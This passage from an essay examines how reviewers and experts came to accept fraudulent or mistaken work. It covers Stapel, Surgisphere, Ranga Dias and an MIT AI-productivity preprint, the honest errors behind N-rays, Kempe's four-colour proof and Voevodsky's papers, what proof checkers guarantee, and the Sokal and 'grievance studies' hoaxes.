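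Stapel's reviewers had less excuse than Schön's, because some of the evidence was in print. One article contained several results such as t = 0.90 with p < .05. A t-value measures the difference between two groups' averages relative to the uncertainty in that difference, and p is the probability of getting a t-value at least that far from zero if there is no real effect. For t = 0.90, that probability is more than a third, however large the groups, so it cannot be below .05. When the Tilburg committee pointed this out, Stapel's co-author was sincerely surprised.

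Other published tables contained series of averages identical to many decimal places. Suppose two averages could each plausibly fall anywhere in the same half-point range and are reported to two decimals. Each then has about 50 possible values, so the chance of a match is roughly 1 in 50, and the chance of four independent matches in a row is about 1 in 6 million. Reviewers also approved papers reporting experiments that would have been practically impossible to carry out and effects that were implausibly large.

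Stapel could always supply a compelling story, and some reviewers made matters worse by asking for tidier results. Co-authors told the committees that editors and reviewers had asked them to leave out variables that spoiled the argument, or experimental conditions that had shown no effect. Some wanted pilot studies added afterwards, which the authors then presented as if they had come first. In the official English translation, quoted by BioEdge, the committees complain that reviews often favoured an "interesting, elegant, concise and compelling story" at the possible expense of scientific diligence.

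The committees also found selective reporting in nearly all the publications they examined, including ones with real data. Co-authors defended it by saying that "everyone in my research environment does the same", according to the English version quoted in *Some statistical dirty laundry* (2013), a blog post on the philosophy of statistics. The committees thought this careless culture partly explained why the fraud lasted so long. A man whose experiments always succeed doesn't stand out much if his honest colleagues publish only their successes.

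Replication didn't expose him either. Few people tried it, and those who failed assumed they lacked his skill. Journals would not publish the failures, so researchers knew only about their own.

Many social psychologists resented the criticism. *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, a reply in the Tilburg university magazine Univers, gives three reasons why reviewers missed the fraud: fraud is so rare that they do not consider it, each of them sees only isolated papers, and fraudsters predict plausible effects. It adds that nobody called Schön's referees sloppy. These reasons explain well why reviewers missed the invented data. One confirmed hypothesis is unremarkable, and only someone who read dozens of Stapel's papers would notice that his hypotheses almost never failed. But a reviewer who believed Stapel was honest but careless could still have caught the impossible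 statistics. Levelt and the other chairs accept that one man's papers cannot represent a whole field, and that other sciences probably have similar problems.

The committees established fraud in Stapel's papers dating back to 2004 and found strong signs of it in papers dating back to 1996. Stapel admitted much of the later fraud but said his research in Amsterdam in the 1990s had been "grey". His fraud therefore went undetected for at least seven years, and perhaps for fifteen.

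### Surgisphere

On 22 May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two antimalarial drugs that some doctors were giving to patients with the disease. According to FDAnews' *Lancet, NEJM Retract COVID-19 Studies for Suspect Data*, the study covered 96,032 hospital patients on six continents, of whom 14,888 had taken the drugs. It reported no benefit from the drugs, and more deaths and heart rhythm disturbances among patients who took them.

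The records came from Surgisphere, a small Chicago company that claimed to have data from more than 1,000 hospitals, according to Live Science. Its founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors. The other three worked at well-known hospitals and universities, including the lead author, Mandeep Mehra, who was at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. On 1 May, the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published another study led by Mehra, in which his team used the same database to investigate whether common blood-pressure drugs were dangerous for people with COVID-19.

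Doctors needed answers to both questions. A randomised trial would take months, but a database this large seemed to offer answers at once. The antimalarials were also a political issue because President Trump had promoted them on little evidence. The World Health Organization (WHO) paused a major trial of hydroxychloroquine because of the *Lancet* findings. Research Professional News' *Papers in Lancet and NEJM retracted over data access issues* reports that the WHO restarted the trial on 3 June, the day before the retraction.

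Readers began to question the database almost immediately. More than 180 scientists, researchers and statisticians signed an open letter to *The Lancet* about where the data came from, according to TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset*, and on 2 June both journals published formal expressions of concern. Mehra and his two *Lancet* co-authors from outside Surgisphere commissioned independent reviewers to examine the records and repeat the analysis. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, its hospital contracts or the report of an audit it said it had undergone. On 4 June the three authors retracted the paper, 13 days after it appeared. The *New England Journal* retracted the other study the same day.

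*Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) refers to analyses "conducted by Surgisphere Corporation" and its founder, so the company had supplied both the records and the results. *Lancet, NEJM retract COVID-19 treatment studies* (Mathias, 2020) reports that the team that published the *New England Journal* study could not get the raw data either. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, all physicians, were well qualified to judge whether the question mattered and whether the findings made medical sense. Readers probably assumed that they had also seen the evidence.

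The authors said only that they could no longer vouch for the primary data, not that Desai had invented the patients. That was enough to justify a retraction. The retraction left the medical question where it had been before the study, since withdrawing an unreliable study of a drug doesn't show that the drug is safe.

### Ranga Dias

Superconductors normally work only when they are very cold, so physicists have long wanted one that works at room temperature. In October 2020 Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester in New York State, reported in *Nature* that he and his colleagues had found one. Their material was a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen that had to be squeezed to about 270 gigapascals, more than two million times atmospheric pressure. The need for such high pressure ruled out most practical uses, but the result would still have been historic.

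Reporters at the journal later obtained the referees' reports on the paper. According to Nature's *Superconductivity scandal* (2024), two of the three referees worried that the paper gave too little information about the compound's chemical structure. After three rounds of review, only one referee supported publication, but did so strongly. The reporters showed the reports to five superconductivity specialists, who shared some of the referees' concerns but thought the editors had not been unreasonable to accept the paper, given what people knew at the time.

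Other physicists saw none of this disagreement and did not know that two of the three referees had not supported publication. The Substack essay *This has got to be bullshit* recalls that many experts believed the discovery because they trusted *Nature*'s standards. Dias and a co-author, Ashkan Salamat, had meanwhile announced a company to develop superconductors. The essay reports that the company later raised $17 million.

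Critics questioned the 2020 data at once, and after a long dispute *Nature* retracted the paper in 2022. In March 2023 the journal nevertheless published a second claim by Dias, that a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen was a superconductor at close to everyday temperatures and pressures. This claim was much easier to test because the compound didn't need extreme pressure. According to ShadowWiki's *Ranga P. Dias*, a group at Nanjing University made the compound in May and saw no such superconductivity, but in June another group posted a preprint supporting Dias. As with Schön, replication alone didn't settle the matter, but by then the earlier retraction had made many physicists suspicious.

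Several of Dias's co-authors then asked *Nature* to retract the second paper, and it did so in November 2023. The request went against the interests of some of them because their doctoral theses relied on the paper's findings, as a statement on Dias's behalf pointed out in Rochester Beacon's *Journal retracts second article led by UR physicist* (2023). In the same statement, Dias denied misconduct and said he would resubmit the work to a journal with a more independent editorial process.

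The students who worked on the first paper later described how they had come to trust it. They saw the most striking data only when Dias sent round a new draft and gave them a couple of hours to comment before he submitted it. When they asked about the data, he told them he had made the measurements before he came to Rochester. They could not check this, just as Schön's colleagues in New Jersey could not inspect a machine in Konstanz.

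Outsiders made progress once they obtained the underlying data. *Physical Review Letters* asked four specialists to investigate a 2021 paper that Dias had co-written. Scientific American's *Controversial Physicist Faces Mounting Accusations of Scientific Misconduct* reports that the data Salamat sent them did not match the published figures, and that two of the four wrote of "apparent data fabrication". The journal decided to retract the paper too.

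Rochester was slower. Its first three inquiries found no misconduct, and investigators interviewed the students only in the fourth, according to *Ranga Dias scandal* (2024), a post on a University of Göttingen physics blog. The fourth took ten months and covered 16 allegations. The outside scientists who conducted it concluded in February 2024 that Dias had committed fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Rochester kept their 124-page report confidential, and the public learned its contents only because of a lawsuit, as Garisto (2024) explains in *official investigation reveals how superconductivity physicist faked blockbuster results*. By November 2024, Dias no longer worked at the university.

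### The MIT preprint

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint called "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". He described a randomised trial in which an unnamed American company gave an AI tool to more than 1,000 researchers who developed new materials. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, he reported that researchers with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

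Economists had many opinions about whether AI would speed up research but very little evidence, and Toner-Rodgers's paper looked like the best evidence available. Two eminent MIT economists praised it in the *Wall Street Journal*. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said he was "floored". Neither was a co-author, though Toner-Rodgers thanked both in a footnote.

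On 16 May 2025 MIT disavowed the preprint. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT's Committee on Discipline states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor used the same words in a joint statement, explaining that they had developed concerns over time and taken them to the university, which reviewed the matter in early February. MIT kept the outcome confidential, citing student privacy law and its own policy, and said only that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the data were invented, altered or drawn from some real source.

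Because of the confidentiality, official bodies cited the preprint well after MIT had begun to look into it. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, cited it on 27 March 2025, and the European Central Bank did so on 1 April.

Outsiders published their own reasons for doubt on the day of MIT's announcement and afterwards. The fullest list is in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a materials scientist. He could think of only a few American companies with so many people developing materials, and none fitted the reported mix of metals, biomaterials and other specialities. He also wondered why a company would run such an elaborate trial on its own staff and then give the results to a first-year student instead of publishing them. Almost every result was large, clear and statistically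 significant, which is unusual in studies of something as messy as a big company.

His technical objections are stronger because they do not depend on guessing how a company would behave. Toner-Rodgers said he had measured each material's novelty by comparing the positions of its atoms with those in known materials. New alloys and new polymers differ from their predecessors in such different ways that measuring both on a single scale would need an elaborate adjustment, and Toner-Rodgers described none. He also scored a material's quality by how close its properties came to their targets. Some properties vary so widely that they would dominate the score, and a material's usefulness often depends on its durability or cost, which is hard to reduce to one number.

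The blogger concludes that the work was entirely fraudulent, which goes further than anything MIT has said publicly. He admits that he didn't read the preprint when it came out, because the finding seemed unsurprising. Most of those who did read it closely were economists, who could judge the statistics, but few of them would have known that the measure of novelty made little sense.

The preprint had not passed peer review. Toner-Rodgers had submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal in the field, and according to his website, the editors had asked him to revise and resubmit it, which is encouraging but not an acceptance. The blogger thinks it would have passed, since an economics journal might not have chosen a materials scientist as a referee. Nobody can know, but the three other cases give little reason to think peer review would have stopped it.

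### How the cases compare

| Case | Who lent it credibility | What outsiders could not see | What exposed it | Time from publication to public disavowal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stapel | His own standing, his co-authors, leading journals | The schools and the completed questionnaires | Three junior researchers who gathered evidence for months | At least 7 years |
| Surgisphere | Three respected physicians, two leading medical journals | The hospital records | Readers' objections, then the company's refusal to release data | 13 days (*Lancet*), 34 days (*New England Journal*) |
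| Dias | *Nature* and one enthusiastic referee | The original measurements | Critics of the data, then his own co-authors and students | About 2 years (2020 paper), 8 months (2023 paper) |
| MIT preprint | Acemoglu and Autor | The company and its records | Concerns that Acemoglu and Autor took to MIT | About 6 months |

In all four cases, one person or company controlled the data and had an ordinary reason for not giving others access. Schools may prefer to deal with a professor they know, hospitals and companies insist on confidentiality, and some scientists bring old measurements to a new job. Everyone else's confidence in the data therefore depended on that one source.

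Readers of the Surgisphere studies and the MIT preprint relied on the reputations of eminent supporters, and readers of Dias's papers relied on the reputation of *Nature*. Stapel won over his students through his own eminence.

All four results were welcome, for different reasons. Stapel gave reviewers the neat stories they asked for, and Dias offered physicists something they had wanted for decades. The MIT preprint put precise numbers on what many people already expected. The *Lancet* study is a less clear example. It pleased doctors who thought promoting hydroxychloroquine was reckless, but it threatened researchers running trials of the drug. That may be one reason it was retracted after only 13 days, since people whose work a finding disrupts have a strong motive to read it closely.

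The practical stakes also help explain the difference in speed. The *Lancet* study affected patients' treatment within days, and thousands of readers knew how hospital records work. Little depended on whether Stapel was right. The committees found that colleagues cited him no more than the average member of his research group, so relatively few people would have noticed that his results did not hold up. The people best placed to catch him were students whose careers he controlled. Peer review explains much less of the difference, because reviewers approved both the *Lancet* study and Stapel's papers.

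Another reason is that the people in charge took on different tasks. Mehra and his colleagues asked Surgisphere to show them the data, and its refusal was enough for them to retract. Rochester had to decide whether Dias had committed misconduct, which could end his career, so it needed much stronger evidence and had to give him a chance to answer. Journals could act faster if they always retracted papers when the data was withheld, but an honest author whose hospital partners refused to release their records would then lose the paper too.

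## Honest errors that convinced whole fields

Experts have also accepted false work from people who believed their own claims and, unlike Schön and Stapel, let colleagues examine their evidence. The physicist René Blondlot let a sceptic watch his experiments, and the mathematicians Alfred Kempe and Vladimir Voevodsky published arguments that any specialist could check line by line. It still took between eighteen months and eleven years for someone to expose the mistakes.

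### N-rays

In the spring of 1903 Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. The claim was plausible because Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered X-rays only eight years earlier and physicists were expecting similar discoveries. According to *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society, many scientists, most of them French, soon reported seeing the rays too. Hundreds of papers followed, 26 of them by Blondlot. The rays supposedly passed through metal but not water and could be stored in a brick. Augustin Charpentier, a medical physicist at Nancy, reported that rabbits, frogs and the human brain gave off N-rays.

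Even believers said the rays were barely detectable. They watched a small electric spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint in a dark room and judged by eye whether it grew slightly brighter. This method was very unreliable because a light near the limit of vision seems to waver as the eye adapts or shifts its gaze, and the spark really did flicker. Observers therefore saw many small changes and had to decide which ones the rays had caused. They usually knew when the rays were supposed to be present, so they could easily get the result they expected without being dishonest.

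Many other physicists saw nothing. Believers replied that the others' eyes were not sensitive enough, much as Schön's rivals later assumed that they lacked his "magic hands". People do differ in how well they see in the dark, so the excuse was reasonable up to a point. But it let believers count every positive result as confirmation while blaming negative ones on bad eyesight, so no number of failures could count against the rays. National pride may also have helped. Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, suggests that French scientists were keen to match a German discovery.

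Robert Wood, an optics specialist at Johns Hopkins University, had looked for the rays without success. He visited Nancy in the summer of 1904 and described what he saw in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints. His hosts first showed him a spark that the rays supposedly brightened, and said it dimmed whenever a hand blocked the rays. Wood saw no change, and they blamed his eyes. He then asked them to watch the screen and call out when his hand was blocking the rays. They never got it right, and they reported the screen brightening and dimming while his hand was still.

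The best-known test used an aluminium prism that was meant to spread the rays into a spectrum. The experimenter located the bright parts of the spectrum by moving a thin line of phosphorescent paint across it. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the experimenter went on finding the bright parts in the same places. Wood also asked his hosts to tell from the screen whether the prism was facing left or right. They were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue. Even three errors are strong evidence against the hosts' claim to see the spectrum clearly, because someone who could tell left from right 95% of the time would get all three wrong only once in 8,000 attempts.

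In another demonstration, holding a steel file near the eyes was supposed to make a dimly lit clock face easier to see. Wood replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same size, although wood was one of the few materials thought to emit no N-rays. The observer still saw the clock more clearly.

These tests were far more informative than another failed replication would have been. Wood secretly changed something that should have affected the observations, but the observer's reports stayed the same. This explained the positive results as well as the negative ones.

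The believers' best evidence was a set of photographs, since a camera isn't influenced by what people expect to see. But Wood noticed that the operator made two images side by side, one with the rays and one without, by shifting the plate by hand every five seconds. Holding it a fraction of a second longer on one side each time would make that image brighter. He proposed a fairer test using two sealed screens that looked identical, one containing wet paper, which should block the rays, and the other containing dry paper. One person would choose the screens, and another, who didn't know which was in use, would take the photographs.

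Physicists who knew the dimensions of the apparatus could have raised one of Wood's objections without visiting Nancy. The rays came through a slit two or three millimetres wide, yet the experimenter claimed to detect bright and dark bands less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. A beam that wide should blur such fine detail. Wood's hosts told him that the lack of blurring was one of the rays' astonishing properties.

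Within months of Wood's letter, almost nobody believed in N-rays, according to APS. Blondlot never accepted that he was wrong and kept working on them for years. But he had behaved as Reich, the journalist who studied Schön, would expect of an honest scientist, by letting a doubter watch, who found the mistake in about three hours.

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians accepted Kempe's argument for eleven years, even though it was fairly short and they could read all of it. Readers of the N-ray papers, by contrast, had to take the observations on trust.

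The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet or a globe so that countries that meet along a border, rather than only at a point, have different colours. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 after colouring a map of the English counties. Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, announced a proof in *Nature* in July 1879 and published it in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, the mathematician William Story read the paper before publication and simplified parts of it. Kempe won great acclaim, and P. G. Tait, a professor at Edinburgh, later published two papers on the theorem.

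In *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, Sipka goes through the argument case by case. Kempe showed, correctly, that every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. He removed one such country, X, coloured the smaller map that remained, and put X back. If X's neighbours use only three colours, X can have the fourth. If they use all four, some of them must change colour to free one for X.

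For this, Kempe used what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain, which consists of a red country and every country that can be reached from it by passing through only red and green countries. Every country bordering the chain is blue or yellow, so swapping red and green throughout the chain can't give two neighbouring countries the same colour.

The proof correctly handles the case where X has four neighbours, in order A (red), B (blue), C (green) and D (yellow). If the red-green chain from A does not include C, swapping its colours turns A green and frees red for X. If the chain includes C, it forms a closed ring with X, with B on one side and D on the other. A blue-yellow chain starting from B cannot cross this ring, so it cannot reach D. Swapping the colours in B's chain then turns B yellow and frees blue for X.

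Now suppose X has five neighbours, in order A (red), B (blue), C (yellow), D (green) and E (blue). The difficult case is when a red-yellow chain connects A to C and a red-green chain connects A to D. To free blue for X, Kempe had to recolour both B and E, so he made two swaps:

- He swapped the blue-green chain containing B, which turned B green. The red-yellow ring through A and C stops this chain from reaching D.
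- He swapped the blue-yellow chain containing E, which turned E yellow. The red-green ring through A and D stops this chain from reaching C.

X's neighbours would then be red, green, yellow, green and yellow, leaving blue for X.

Either swap works alone, but in 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, pointed out that the two chains may touch. If a green country in B's chain borders a yellow country in E's chain, making both swaps turns both countries blue.

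Heawood used a fairly large map, but nine countries are enough to show the problem. X is in the middle, A to E form a ring around it, and Y, Z and R lie outside the ring.

| Country | Neighbours | Colour before | Colour after both swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X, B, E, Y, Z | red | red |
| B | X, A, C, Y | blue | green |
| C | X, B, D, Y, R | yellow | yellow |
| D | X, C, E, Z, R | green | green |
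| E | X, A, D, Z | blue | yellow |
| Y | A, B, C, Z, R | green | **blue** |
| Z | A, D, E, Y, R | yellow | **blue** |
| R | C, D, Y, Z | red | red |

The red-yellow chain runs from A through Z and R to C, and the red-green chain runs from A through Y and R to D, so this is Kempe's difficult case. B's blue-green chain contains only B and Y, and E's blue-yellow chain only E and Z. Swapping the colors in both of these chains makes Y and Z blue, even though they share a border.

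Making the swaps one after the other doesn't help. Once Y has turned blue, E's blue-yellow chain extends through Z and Y to C. Swapping that chain turns E yellow but also turns C blue, so X still has neighbours of all four colours. The map is easy to colour another way, for example with X and Y blue, A and D red, C and Z yellow, and the other three green, so Heawood had refuted Kempe's proof but not the theorem.

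Sipka offers two reasons why readers missed the flaw. Kempe's paper has 16 diagrams, but they are simple, mostly illustrate definitions, and never show the argument working on a complicated map. The rest is almost entirely prose, which reads well but is hard to verify. The order of the argument probably also helped hide the flaw. Readers had seen several single swaps succeed before they reached the double swap, so this last step looked like more of the same.

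Kempe's theorem was true even though his proof was wrong, so nobody who relied on it would ever have found a map that needed five colours. Only someone reading the proof could have discovered the error.

Kempe reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said he could not repair it. In 1896, six years after Heawood's paper, the Belgian mathematician Charles de la Vallée Poussin pointed out the same flaw, apparently without knowing about that paper, which suggests that a careful reader could find the mistake.

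Heawood salvaged part of the argument and used it to prove that five colours are always enough. With a fifth colour available, X is left without a colour only if its five neighbours all have different colours, and one swap then frees a colour for it.

Some wrong proofs of the four-color theorem were shown to be wrong within a day, and such mistakes are rarely recorded. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, recounts that in about 1935 the German mathematician Ernst Witt thought he had proved the theorem. He and his friend Heinrich Heesch wanted to show the proof to Richard Courant, who was about to leave for Berlin, so they bought tickets and explained it on the train. Courant was not convinced, and Heesch found the error on the way home.

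Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the four color theorem in 1976, using Kempe's chains and 1,200 hours of computer time to work through around 1,500 arrangements of countries. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* reports that most mathematicians refused to accept a computer's proof, although according to MacTutor, independent checks soon convinced everyone. Mathematicians had been quicker to accept Kempe's false proof, which, unlike the computer's, they could read.

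### The errors in Voevodsky's papers

In the slides for his lecture *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) described two serious errors in his own published work. They are harder to blame on loose standards than Kempe's error in the 1870s, because Voevodsky was one of the leading mathematicians of his generation and won the Fields Medal in 2002.

Vladimir Voevodsky made an error in a paper he wrote in 1992–93 on motivic cohomology, an abstract branch of algebraic geometry. From 1993 several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own research, and none of them noticed anything wrong. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another eminent mathematician, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky then discovered that the proof of a key lemma (an intermediate result) was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker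 version that was good enough for every application, and the correction appeared in 2006.

The second error was worse, because the main theorem was false. Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov claimed to have proved an idea of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck that connects certain algebraic structures with shapes that may bend and stretch. Voevodsky dates the paper to 1989, but the Institute for Advanced Study's official list of his works gives 1990 for the announcement and 1991 for the full version. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument that the theorem could not be true. Voevodsky did not accept this until the autumn of 2013. He told Nautilus that he and Kapranov had proved the claim in all the difficult cases but "never bothered to check" the simple one, where it failed.

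The dispute took fifteen years to settle, partly because Simpson had a counterexample but could not point to the faulty step in the proof. As with a failed replication, the mistake could have been in either the original work or the challenge to it. Even now, the official list places the error only "probably" in one particular lemma. Voevodsky also blamed reputation. He and Kapranov were well known by 1998, and other researchers quietly stopped using the theorem without challenging them about it.

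Voevodsky thought the error in the lemma went undetected because a technical argument "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to verify and resembles arguments that readers already know to be correct. Readers in a hurry can reasonably focus on checking work that looks less reliable. But an author who makes a mistake usually believes the argument and writes it up as confidently as a correct one.

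Voevodsky's explanation fits Kempe fairly well. The double swap looked like the single swaps before it, and Kempe was supported by his former teacher Arthur Cayley, a leading mathematician. But the proof wasn't especially difficult, so mathematicians can evidently overlook errors in easier arguments too. Trust doesn't always prevent checking, either. Voevodsky recalled that Andrei Suslin found a mistake in an important 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch soon after it came out. The repair replaced one paragraph with 30 pages and wasn't public until 1993.

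Nautilus puts Voevodsky's record at two errors in about 60 papers, a reasonable rate for one person but one that could be serious for a field. As Quanta Magazine (2015) explains, proofs rely on other proofs, so a flaw in one affects everything that depends on it. Suppose a result relies on 20 earlier papers, and each independently has a 1-in-30 chance of a serious error. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (29/30)²⁰, or about 49%. This figure is only illustrative, because Voevodsky worked in an unusually difficult area, many errors are repairable, and a paper rarely depends on everything in the papers it cites. His true error rate could also be higher, since the two errors are only the ones that somebody found.

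### What a proof checker guarantees

"This story got me scared," Voevodsky wrote of the faulty lemma. He had been developing a new and even more complicated theory, and he doubted that anyone, including himself, would catch his mistakes. He largely gave up that research and turned to proof assistants, software that checks proofs. The first, Automath, dates from 1968, but when Voevodsky looked for a practical one in about 2000, he found none. He thought this was partly because the standard foundations of mathematics were badly suited to the task, so he spent much of the rest of his career developing new ones. By 2014 he was doing his own mathematics with a proof assistant and no longer worried constantly about errors.

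A proof checker is software that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed logical rules. The user first writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language. The software rejects an invalid step even if it looks correct or its author is eminent. If Kempe had used a proof checker, he would have had to prove that no two neighbouring countries had the same colour after both swaps. He could have proved this for either swap separately but not for both together, so the checker would have rejected his proof.

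Users still have to trust the software. In many systems, most of the program only helps people write proofs, and a small core does the final checking. The blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) calls this core the "trusted kernel". If the kernel is sound, a bug elsewhere may waste the user's time but shouldn't let a false proof through. Readers also need to know whether the proof uses any extra assumptions, because the software will accept a conclusion that follows from a false assumption.

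The guarantee is therefore that the formal statement follows from the stated assumptions. People still have to decide whether that statement is the theorem they had in mind. Voevodsky's slides separate the formal rules, which a computer can apply, from the meaning people give to the sentences and the way they translate ordinary mathematics into them. That translation involves choices. According to *In Memoriam* (2018), a posthumous tribute, even the notion of a proposition was not part of his formal language, so he had to choose a definition.

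A bad definition can make a famous theorem trivial. Suppose someone formalising the four-colour theorem accidentally defined two countries as neighbours only if they shared their entire borders, instead of any stretch of border. Almost no countries would then be neighbours, and it would be easy to prove that four colours are enough. A proof checker would correctly accept the proof, and the file might still be called "four-colour theorem". A person would have to read the definition and notice that it didn't describe real maps.

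Translating a proof into formal language also takes work. In 2015 Quanta Magazine reported that many mathematicians thought it too cumbersome to be worthwhile, and *Proofs for a Price* (De Toffoli, 2024) still describes it as hard, though AI systems have since begun to do much of it. Once a proof has been translated, readers have much less to check. To trust a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, a reader needs to understand its definitions of a map, a border and a colouring, but does not have to check 1,500 arrangements of countries. The benefit is smaller in motivic cohomology, where the definitions are so difficult that only a few specialists could tell whether the formal versions were right.

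## Hoax papers in humanities journals

In 1996 *Social Text*, an American cultural studies journal, published a deliberately nonsensical article by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University. Sokal suspected that parts of the humanities had stopped caring whether arguments made sense, and he wanted to see if the journal would print it. Like the readers who missed Alfred Kempe's honest mistake, the editors had the whole argument in front of them. Some twenty years later, three critics of gender studies tried something similar with 20 papers, and journals accepted seven.

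### Sokal's article

Sokal called his article "Transgressing the Boundaries: Towards a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity". Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, and quantum gravity is the unfinished attempt to reconcile gravity with quantum physics. According to Physics Today, he claimed that quantum gravity undermined the concept of existence and so made way for a "liberatory science". He revealed the hoax a couple of weeks after publication in an essay for the magazine *Lingua Franca*, "A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies". He pointed out there that in his second paragraph he had declared, without argument, that physical reality itself, not just physicists' theories about it, is "at bottom a social and linguistic construct".

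Other passages misused mathematics. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel picked one out in a letter printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996). In that passage, Sokal compared liberal feminists, who settle for legal equality and being "pro-choice", with liberal mathematicians, who settle for Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard assumptions, or axioms, from which mathematicians derive nearly everything else. He wrote that these axioms reflected their nineteenth-century liberal origins by including an axiom of equality, and that mathematicians added only the axiom of choice.

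Both comparisons are puns. In set theory, two sets are equal if they have the same members. The axiom of choice, which has nothing to do with abortion, states that for any collection of non-empty sets with no members in common, there is another set containing exactly one member of each. If the sets are the classes in a school, this is obvious, because someone can pick one pupil from every class. Mathematicians need the axiom for infinite collections, where there may be no rule for picking the members.

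Sokal claimed that the mathematician Paul Cohen had proved the standard axioms of set theory inadequate for a "liberatory mathematics". Cohen's result was about whether those axioms can settle the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Boghossian and Nagel call such errors elementary blunders, and a mathematics undergraduate would probably have found them absurd.

*Social Text* did not use outside referees. Andrew Ross, one of its editors, explained how the journal had handled Sokal's article in a statement preserved in Rolfe Windward's mailing-list post *Re: Sokal article* (1996). The editors didn't know Sokal and found the article "a little hokey". They decided it was a scientist's earnest attempt to find support for his field in postmodern philosophy, and thought such good faith might be worth encouraging. They would have rejected the same article from a humanities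 scholar as sophomoric or out of date.

Ross says the editors asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophical speculation and most of the footnotes. Sokal resisted, and the article's fate was undecided for some months. The editors then put together a special issue on the "Science Wars", a quarrel between scientists and the scholars who study science as a social activity. They decided that Sokal's article would fit there and never asked a physicist to read it.

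In *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*, Sokal says that parts of this chronology conflict with letters and emails he had kept, and that the editors' explanation, if true, may be more damning than the hoax. He has a point, because by their own account the editors thought the article was weak and printed it partly because a physicist had written it. Bertram Batlogg's reputation had a similar effect on people who doubted Schön's results, but deferring to Batlogg was more reasonable because he was an expert in the field.

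The editors could also have rejected the article without knowing any physics. Teri Reynolds, a doctoral student who worked on both physics and literature, complained in Lingua Franca that much of it was incomprehensible, which defeats the purpose of writing for people in other fields. Steven Fuller, a sociologist with an article in the same special issue, was also fooled. Like the editors, he noticed that something was odd but found an innocent explanation. He admitted that he had taken Sokal for a physicist who knew too little about the history of his subject.

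### Whether the editors were entitled to trust him

The literary scholar Stanley Fish defended the journal in the *New York Times*. He argued that research depends on sincerity, because scientists do not re-establish every fact they use and have to take their colleagues' reports on faith. In his view, Sokal had disguised the deception so carefully that only a deeply suspicious reader would have detected it, and so Sokal, rather than the journal, threatened intellectual standards.

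Boghossian and Nagel accept that referees have to take reports of experiments on trust, but Sokal had instead offered an interpretation of existing physics. The editors' job was to judge whether his arguments were cogent, which was "fully open to view", and they could do that without knowing whether he believed them.

Boghossian and Nagel have the stronger argument. Fish's argument, like Levy's defence of trust as the default, is strongest for claims that readers can't check, but anyone can look up the axiom of choice. The editors may not have known enough mathematics to see the problem themselves, but their journal was in a university city and they could have asked someone.

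Fish's argument does apply to whether Sokal meant what he wrote. The editors had no way to check this, and the article's value depended on it if they wanted an example of how physicists approach philosophy. Ross says they did read it this way, as a curiosity whose scholarly worth they didn't have to judge. But they relied on readers to infer this from the article's place in a special issue.

Sokal soon claimed less for the hoax. At first he said it showed that fashionable parts of the academic left had been "getting intellectually lazy". A year later, in an essay quoted by the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi (2018), he wrote that "not much can be deduced" from the fact of publication. He thought it showed only that the editors of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty by publishing an article on quantum physics that they admitted they could not understand. He did not think it showed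 that cultural studies was nonsense, or even that its standards were generally lax.

### The "grievance studies" papers

Some of Sokal's imitators chose easy targets. In 2017 the philosopher Peter Boghossian (not the Paul Boghossian who had defended Sokal) and the mathematician James Lindsay published "The Conceptual Penis as a Social Construct". It blamed the concept of the penis for climate change. According to the sociologist Lagerspetz (2020), a journal of masculinity studies had rejected it. Boghossian and Lindsay then placed it in a weak social science journal that charged a publication fee, which an anonymous benefactor paid.

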